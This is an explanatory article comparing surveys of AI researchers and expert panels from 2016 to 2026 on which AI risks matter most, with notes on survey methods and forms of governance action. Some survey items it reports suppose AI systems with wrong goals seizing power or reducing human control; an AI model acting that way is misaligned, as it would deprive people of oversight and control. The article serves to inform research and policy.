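# Which AI risks researchers consider most urgent, and how governance compares

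## What do surveys of AI researchers measure, and what counts as governance action?

Since 2016, several research groups have surveyed people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) about the harm it might do. Some surveys cover AI researchers, meaning people who work or publish on AI methods or the study of AI. Others cover AI experts more broadly, including specialists in policy, law, security and risk. Respondents have judged risks such as military use, surveillance, false information, job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Over the same period, governments have begun to make rules for AI, ranging from joint declarations to statutes with fines. How researchers' worries compare with governments' rules depends on what the survey questions measured and what counts as a rule.

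### Severity, likelihood, concern and priority

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated time. Priority is how much attention a respondent thinks a risk deserves compared with other risks. Concern, a looser notion, is how worried a respondent says they are, and it can be based on severity, likelihood or both.

Suppose a survey respondent is comparing two risks over the next five years. She thinks fraud with cloned voices has a 95% chance of happening and would cost $10 billion, while an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 2% chance and would cost $300 billion. She would rank the grid attack first by severity and the fraud first by likelihood. Multiplying cost by probability gives an expected loss of $9.5 billion for the fraud and $6 billion for the grid attack, but raising her grid estimate from 2% to 4% would reverse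 the order. She might still give the grid attack priority, because banks and police already work on fraud and an extra dollar would do more elsewhere. If she is asked only which risk concerns her more, either answer is reasonable.

Researchers' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they think it is. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate how much concern various scenarios deserve. They acknowledge that a high rating might mean "disastrous", "likely" or both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of AI experts for severity ratings and top concerns separately. The risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 by concern and twentieth by severity.

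A "severity" score may also reflect likelihood. Each member of that panel spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. Someone who puts 50 points on negligible, 30 on the middle level and 20 on catastrophic has a mean score of 2.4. If she came to think the catastrophe less likely but just as bad, her score would fall. The panel's severity ranking is therefore closer to a ranking by expected harm, while the points on the top level separately estimate the likelihood of catastrophe.

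Surveys can also measure policy preferences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Respondents could favour this because of one risk or several, so the preference alone doesn't show which risks concern them.

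### Five question formats

An open-text question lets respondents raise worries that no survey writer thought of. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand. One member of the team tried out categories on a tenth of the answers and arrived at 65. The team then settled on 51 for the whole set, assigning up to three to each answer. The choice of categories affects how large each worry looks; the team counted "existential risk" and "alignment and control" separately, for example.

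With a tick list, respondents mark every item that applies. The UCL team took theirs from an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, to compare researchers' answers with the public's. A tick shows that the respondent thinks AI could do a certain kind of harm, but not how severe or likely they think it is, and respondents can tick every box. Saeri and colleagues allowed only three choices out of 24, which comes closer to measuring priority.

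Respondents judge each risk separately on a rating scale. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers to rate eleven scenarios for the next thirty years on a four-point scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern". A researcher could rate all eleven as extreme, so the ranking comes only from the percentages for the whole group. Agreement scales are also rating scales. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" has no fixed probability, so two people who both put the chance at 2% could answer differently.

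A probability estimate avoids that problem because the question fixes the outcome and the respondent supplies a percentage. Grace and colleagues used this format to ask about existential risk, which they described as human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. They wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one at random to see how much the wording mattered.

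Critics also attack this format most. O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team values its own respondents' answers for what they reveal about present perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. Katja Grace, who leads the survey with the probability questions, agrees that the numbers are rough. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she argues that every policy decision is already a bet on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever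 decides. Both sides can be right, because the percentages are decent evidence of what researchers believe and much weaker evidence of what will happen.

A Delphi study surveys anonymous experts in several rounds, letting them see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, participants received charts of the group's ratings and the anonymized written reasons. This method can remove disagreement that comes only from misreading a definition, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so each severity figure is based on ratings from between 34 and 163 people.

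### Who answers, and who does not

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey team draws the people it invites. No ready-made list of AI researchers existed, as O'Donovan and colleagues point out, so teams build their own. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Grace. For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, it invited authors from two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and for its 2023 survey it invited authors from six venues. Baobao Zhang and colleagues also surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. The UCL frame is much broader, with 165,226 authors of AI-related papers from an online archive, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed its own members.

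A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on who counts as having answered. UCL sent 99,516 invitations; 7,595 people began the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began. AI Impacts gives UCL's rate as 4%, which fits the number in the analysis, and compares it with 15% for its own 2023 survey, which had 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses. If only people who finished count, the rates are about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts.

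Payment may explain part of the gap. AI Impacts offered $50 after a pilot in which paid invitees answered more often, while UCL offered nothing. But payment cannot explain all of it, because *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also paid about $50 and recruited authors from the same six venues, yet its sample was only 6.2% of the people who received the invitation. Luye Bao and colleagues, who approached only corresponding authors on scientific papers, had a response rate of 8%.

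Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who do not answer a survey hold different views from people who do. A low response rate makes this error possible but does not prove it. For example, a survey might go to 1,000 researchers, half of them worried about AI. If 20% of the worried half and 10% of the other half reply, the survey gets 150 replies, a response rate of 15%, and two thirds of the replies come from worried people.

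A reader commenting under Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers with no worries about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey. Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. She also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster as respondents overall. This is her strongest argument, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey to air their views on it. Smaller distortions remain possible. For example, women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

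### AI researchers and AI experts

News reports often use "AI experts" and "AI researchers" interchangeably. Tech Brew (2025) introduced UCL's respondents as "AI experts" and a few lines later called them AI researchers. A Gizmodo headline about what "the average expert" thinks was based on a monthly panel. Its organisers describe it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* as a mix of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports on a survey of foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Pew Research Center also calls its 1,013 specialist respondents "AI experts".

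The label matters because the groups know different things. An AI researcher may understand how a model works but have no special knowledge of labour markets or the laws of war. Specialists in AI risk are more likely to have studied these subjects, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. They also defined experts broadly, as people with either at least two years in a relevant job (at a laboratory, government agency or think tank, for example) or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

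Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, surveyed before it began, gave a median answer of around 50% to a question about extinction. AI researchers had earlier given 5% on an almost identical question. Small changes in wording, a different answer format and a gap of more than two years may account for some of the difference, but the audience was also self-selected.

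Open letters are even further from a representative sample. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that these employees publicly support the request, but not what share of their colleagues agree. The signatories want the government to act, but their letter is not itself a government action.

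### Forms of governance action

Governance action is what governments and international bodies do about a risk. Its main forms run, roughly, from weak to strong:

- In a declaration, governments state common aims and accept no legal duties. The Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, is one.
- In a voluntary commitment, a company or a state promises particular conduct and remains free to stop. The White House obtained such promises from leading AI companies in July 2023.
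- A standard is a set of recommended practices from a recognised body, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Organisations may ignore it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.
- An order comes from a president, a minister or an agency. It can bind at once, but a successor can withdraw it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI.
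- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and repealing it takes another vote. The European Union's AI Act belongs at this level.
- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and can reach conduct that no single country controls.
- Enforcement is what happens when an authority investigates, fines, blocks or prosecutes somebody under a rule.

The order is approximate, because a treaty without inspectors may restrain less than a statute with heavy fines. The scale excludes public spending because a government can pay for research on a risk without requiring anyone to do anything.

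Companies also make promises that don't involve a government. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records several from September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI each committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models. Such promises may well change how a company behaves, but they are not governance action as defined here.

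Four tests establish how far governance of a given risk has gone:

1. Does a rule cover the risk?
2. Does the rule bind, or may its addressees ignore it?
3. Is the rule in force?
4. Has an authority enforced it?

Suppose that a parliament passes a statute in 2026 that bans secret facial recognition in public places from 2028, with an exception for the army. The statute covers police surveillance and binds the police, but it is not yet in force. It fails the first test for military surveillance because the army is exempt. The fourth test requires caution because an authority that has brought no cases may lack staff, everyone may be complying, or the rule may have taken effect only last month.

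### The main surveys from 2016 to 2026

Survey years are the years in which respondents answered, except where the table gives a publication year. AI Impacts also ran its survey in 2024 but had not released the results as of October 2025.

| Year | Survey | Respondents | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts, first survey | 352 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML |
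| 2022 | AI Impacts, second survey | 738 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML |
| 2022 | Michael and colleagues | 327 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences |
| 2023 | AI Impacts, third survey (Grace and colleagues) | 2,778 | Authors at six leading AI venues |
| 2024 | UCL (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4,260 | Authors of AI-related papers in an online archive |
| 2025 (publication) | AAAI | 475 | Members of the society |
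| 2025 (publication) | Pew Research Center | 1,013 | "AI experts" |
| 2025 (publication) | Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | AI scientists, from authors of journal papers |
| 2025 | Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | 272 | AI experts from 37 countries |
| 2026 (publication) | Council on Foreign Relations (Brandt and Segal) | 350 | Foreign policy experts |

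## Which risks come first when thousands of AI researchers are asked?

When UCL and AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, most of the top worries were about what people might do with AI, such as spreading false information or committing crimes. Disasters caused by AI systems with the wrong goals ranked lower in both surveys. In an older survey, from 2019, bias in criminal justice and the safety of self-driving cars ranked highest, but only by tiny margins. The three teams used different lists of risks and asked different questions about them, which affects what each ranking means.

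### Open answers in the UCL survey

The UCL team ran its survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and O'Donovan and colleagues published their analysis in March 2026. The team invited a random selection of researchers with papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing posted since January 2020. Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questionnaire was only in English.

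When asked an open question about what worried them most, respondents most often named malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public (10.6% of 3,718 answers). Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, followed at 9.9%, then misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. The next most common were public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%).

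Several of the risks that feature most in policy debates ranked lower. Privacy and "alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, each accounted for 4.0% of answers. Concentration of power accounted for 3.9%, inequality for 3.8% and existential risk for 3.4%. In 1.4% of answers, researchers said that nothing about AI worried them.

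Small gaps between these figures mean little, because even in a perfectly random sample of this size, a share of 4% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. Privacy, control, power and inequality are therefore effectively tied, with existential risk barely below them. Malicious use and misuse are also too close to rank, and they overlap in meaning. The team's example of a "misuse" answer describes a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which could just as well be malicious use. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so harm from the way people use AI is a much bigger worry than any single category suggests.

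Combining related categories would change the order. Alignment and control plus existential risk would make up at most 7.4% of answers, about the same as jobs. The true figure may be lower because one answer could count in both categories. Adding worries about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) would raise the maximum to 10.4%, roughly level with malicious use. Concentration of power would also grow, to at most 9.2%, if combined with the profit motive (3.2%) and criticism of big technology companies (2.1%). Misinformation would reach at most 12.5% with manipulation (1.9%), low-quality AI content (1.1%) and the difficulty of telling machines from people (0.7%).

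The 51 categories include none for surveillance or military use. The closest is geopolitics, which covers international competition and conflict and accounts for 0.2% of answers, from fewer than ten people. One respondent worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" use AI. The team filed that answer under malicious use, although that category's definition mentions only criminals and members of the public. Answers about state surveillance could similarly be under privacy, malicious use or concentration of power.

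The published categories therefore don't show how many researchers named either risk. The number was probably not large, since the team gave separate categories to some very rare worries, such as a lack of public participation in AI governance (0.1%). But the count would leave out any respondent who worried about weapons but worried even more about something else.

Respondents' worries varied with who they were and what they expected from AI. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). About half of respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The team didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Researchers at companies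 named hype more often than others (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), but almost none named harm to the environment.

The team compared groups on five characteristics, with dozens of categories to choose from, so a few of these differences could be due to chance. The two-point gap on jobs could easily be one of them, but chance is very unlikely to explain the company researchers' greater worry about hype.

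### The tick list and the British public

On the UCL tick list of possible harms, the top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

Data use scored much higher here than in the open answers, where privacy had 4.0% and problems with training data 1.1%. A researcher can agree that AI might misuse people's data without thinking it the worst thing about AI. Answers to another question suggest that the concern is widespread. Only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some restriction, such as a right to opt out or a requirement for explicit permission.

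The British public, asked about the same list in 2023, chose the same top three as the researchers. The rankings diverged from fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and the researchers put less social interaction. The UCL team had expected the two groups to differ markedly and was surprised by how much they agreed about harms.

Researchers and the public disagreed far more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Among researchers, 87% thought that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not expect one.

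The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, and the public answered at least eight months earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial gap between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue, which removes one possible objection. But ticks don't measure severity or likelihood, so the two groups could share top choices and still give those harms different weight or different shares of a budget.

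The UCL team concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology, whose main dangers come from how people deploy it. It argues that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The open answers show that existential risk is the main worry of only a small minority, but other researchers may also worry about it. The question asked for one worry, so a researcher who feared both fraud and extinction had to choose between them, a problem that rating scales avoid.

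### Eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, 1,345 researchers rated their concern about AI Impacts' eleven scenarios as none, a little, substantial or extreme. The table ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme". Grace and colleagues give the exact combined share for "substantial" and "extreme" for six scenarios and report only that it exceeded 30% for each of the others.

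| Place by "extreme" concern | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others | 71% |
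| 5 | AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend less time with one another because they spend more with AI | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
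| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives | over 30% |

Grace and colleagues report that, for six of the eleven scenarios, more than half of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. Respondents could also add a scenario of their own, but only 115 did, which suggests that the list covered most of what they had in mind or that few wanted to write an answer.

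False information is clearly first. With this many respondents, the margin of error is two to three percentage points, much less than the gap between 86% and 79%. Authoritarian control, dangerous groups and inequality are too close to rank, and their order changes with the measure. Inequality is ahead of dangerous groups if only "extreme" answers count and slightly behind if "substantial" ones count too.

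Harms involving power rank much higher here than in the UCL open answers. Nearly three quarters of respondents saw serious cause for concern in authoritarian rulers using AI on their own populations, which presumably involves a lot of surveillance. Almost as many said the same about inequality, which was at 3.8% in the UCL survey. The results probably differ because many researchers take these risks seriously but would name something else first.

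The survey's list of scenarios includes none about military use of AI. It doesn't list cyberattacks separately either, though they might count among the "powerful tools" of dangerous groups. It covers privacy only as part of what a controlling government might violate.

The two scenarios that describe a loss of control came seventh and tenth. The median estimate of existential risk in the same survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Many respondents evidently thought such a disaster possible without giving it their highest level of concern. Answers to a separate question partly explain this. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

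The scenarios about jobs also ranked low, in ninth and eleventh place, but they described drastic outcomes. A researcher might expect millions of people to lose their jobs and still doubt that "near-full automation" will leave most people powerless within thirty years. Grace and colleagues compare their 47% with polls of the American public from the same year, in which 68% were concerned about mass unemployment (Harvard CAPS/Harris) and 50% about AI replacing jobs (YouGov). They suggest that part of the difference comes from how extreme the outcomes sounded.

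Researchers and the American public had similar levels of concern about false information. About 80% of the 2,068 registered voters in the Harris poll considered it an important concern, and misleading video and audio fakes were the most common worry in the YouGov poll, at 85%. With the UCL comparison, these results make false information the risk on which researchers and the public agree most consistently. Agreement across several surveys is decent evidence that the concern is real and widespread. It is much weaker evidence of how much damage false information will do, since all of these people were reading the same news about deepfakes.

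### Thirteen governance issues in 2019

Researchers gave a rather different order before chatbots became widely used. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019, in which 524 of the 3,030 conference authors contacted answered at least some questions. Each respondent saw five issues drawn at random from a list of thirteen. They scored how important it was for technology companies and governments to "carefully manage" each one over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Between 147 and 179 researchers scored each issue. The team compared their scores with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

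| Issue | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
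| Cyberattacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| Alignment with human values | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The researchers considered almost every issue important, and most of the scores are too close to rank reliably. When Zhang and colleagues compared the issues with one near the top and corrected for the number of comparisons, only four scored significantly lower: alignment, unemployment, bias in hiring, and US–China competition. The survey therefore does not show that researchers cared more about data privacy (2.55) than about autonomous weapons (2.47) or cyberattacks (2.40). The public's scores are even closer together, differing by at most 0.15 points.

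The wording of the items also matters, because several named a remedy as well as a problem. The item on weapons was about developing treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire on targets without further human input. A researcher who feared such weapons but doubted that treaties would work might have given it a low score. The item on unemployment was about guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation, a policy some respondents may have disliked. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the item on US–China competition, where respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce it by careful management.

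Researchers rated surveillance differently depending on where they had studied. Those with first degrees from Europe gave it 2.81, their highest score for any issue, compared with 2.52 for those from North America and 2.39 for those from Asia. The 27 who had studied in China gave it 2.10. The groups are small, but the gap between Europe and Asia is much larger than chance would normally produce. A worldwide average can therefore hide disagreement between regions, and it depends partly on how many people from each region answer.

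Ratings may also depend on where researchers work. The roughly fifty respondents from industry who rated data privacy gave it 2.71 on average, compared with 2.50 from academics. They also rated surveillance higher, at 2.67 compared with 2.47. People at companies may know more about how much personal data their employers hold, but with groups of this size, the differences could be due to chance. Of all respondents, 80% worked in academia, compared with 68% of a random sample of people who hadn't responded.

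The 2019 results are most useful for showing what researchers cared about before the recent boom. The main issues then were mostly failures of systems that made decisions about people or drove cars. Fake content already scored high, and four years later it was the top concern among AI Impacts' respondents. Some of that rise may be due to better image and text generators, and some to the surveys asking different questions. The 2019 list also had no item on inequality or the concentration of power, so these surveys cannot show whether concern about them has grown.

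### The three orders compared

All three teams had collected their answers by July 2024, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Researchers' views had already shifted in some respects by then. The share of AI Impacts' respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in its first survey, in 2016, to 70% in 2023. In the 2022 survey, respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060; a year later, that date was 2047. Yet the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes from such machines was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. More capable AI may have changed researchers' priorities since 2024, but the earlier results are not a reliable guide to how.

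The table shows how the main risks ranked in each survey. Ranks are out of 51 categories of open answers for UCL, eleven scenarios ordered by "extreme" concern for AI Impacts, and thirteen issues for the 2019 survey.

| Risk | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 3rd | 1st | joint 6th |
| Harm by criminals or dangerous groups | 1st (malicious use) | 5th | 9th (cyberattacks) |
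| Surveillance or control by the state | no category | 3rd | 5th |
| Privacy | joint 9th | not on the list | 4th |
| Military use | no category | not on the list | joint 6th (autonomous weapons) |
| Concentration of power | 13th | not on the list | not on the list |
| Inequality | joint 14th | 4th | not on the list |
| Jobs | 4th | 9th and 11th | 11th |
| Bias | 8th | 6th | 1st (criminal justice) and 12th (hiring) |
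| Loss of control | joint 9th (alignment and control) and 16th (existential risk) | 7th and 10th | 10th (alignment) |

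## Which risks do expert panels judge most severe in the next few years?

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks ranked at or near the top when 272 AI experts estimated how much harm AI will do by 2030, in a Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025. The concentration of power was close behind, and false information, the greatest concern among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, came fifth. In May and June 2026, a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave much lower probabilities of a global catastrophe, largely because its question described something far worse.

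### The Delphi panel and its scale of harm

The core team behind the Delphi study works at MIT FutureTech, a research group, and at the University of Queensland. The team emailed experts from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a sign-up form for volunteers, and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people it invited by email or nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 109 more participants came through the form and the networks, and a response rate for those two routes cannot be calculated.

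The panel represents people who study AI risk better than it represents people who build AI. Of the panellists who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government. Four in five panellists who gave a region were in North America or Europe. More than half (57%) claimed expertise in failures of AI governance, compared with 31% for weapons and cyberattacks.

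The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, a database whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists. For each risk they knew about, panellists answered a question, published by MIT FutureTech, about the next five years: "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur"? The scale described each of the five levels for ten kinds of harm, four of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
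|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
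| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or the collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists were to rate it by whichever harm reached the highest level, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, which is far less than most people would value a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale's columns may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

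The team originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tested the questionnaire, because some risks already cost more than that each year. The increase left a gap in the scale, so a panellist who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic".

The question also doesn't specify whether many small losses can add up to a catastrophe. One panellist wrote that it would be hard for practical measures against discrimination by AI to keep losses under $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion, the catastrophic threshold, in five years without any single disaster. Another panellist might have imagined one sudden event and given a much lower probability.

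### The five most severe risks

Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual, the scenario in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. The 95% confidence intervals show how much each mean could plausibly change with a different sample of similar experts.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
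|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by writing malware or designing a biological weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are able to do such things, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, since an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count as either. The nearly identical scores for the two categories are therefore not independent.

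Competitive dynamics means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Its score presumably includes some of the harm from cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

The five means are within 0.05 points of one another, so their order means little. The probabilities differ more. Dangerous capabilities' lead over false information is probably not due to chance, but the intervals for the top four overlap heavily. Each risk also had a different set of raters. Between 68 and 120 panellists claimed expertise in each of the five, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

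The risks rank differently by mean severity than by probability of catastrophe because the mean, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, is a weighted average of all five levels. Suppose experts divide their points as follows for two invented risks.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5 | 15 | 30 | 29 | 21 | 3.46 |
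| Risk B | 2 | 10 | 38 | 37 | 13 | 3.49 |

Risk A is much more likely to end in catastrophe, but it is also more likely to do little harm. Risk B has a slightly higher mean because the experts are more confident that it will do serious damage. False information resembles risk B. Its probability of catastrophe is modest, so its high mean must come from the "substantial" and "severe" levels. AI misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, resembles risk A. The panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, more than false information, but it ranked outside the top five by mean severity.

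The probability of catastrophe is a better guide than the mean for someone who wants to prevent the largest losses. The mean gives every step on the scale equal weight, but moving from negligible to minor adds at most $1 million in losses, while moving from severe to catastrophic adds at least $90 billion. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, twice the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing $5 billion.

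The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These risks are not independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the figures. For example, a single AI-assisted attack on several countries' power grids could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

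Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, argues that people would not tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe in nuclear power or aviation. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument based on American agencies' dam safety standards. The comparison is reasonable if the probabilities are roughly right, but for most AI risks the panel had nothing like the decades of accident records that engineers can check their estimates against. The team also acknowledges that small changes to the scale could have moved some risks across the 10% line.

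### What mitigation might achieve

The panel also rated each risk in a second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make practical and cost-effective efforts against AI risks. Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each; inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power, were at 11% each. No risk fell below 5%.

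Risks with a higher starting probability had more room to fall, so proportional changes are more informative than percentage-point changes. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. The probabilities for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell by a little over two fifths. The probability for concentration of power fell by slightly less, from 18% to 11%. One panellist called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

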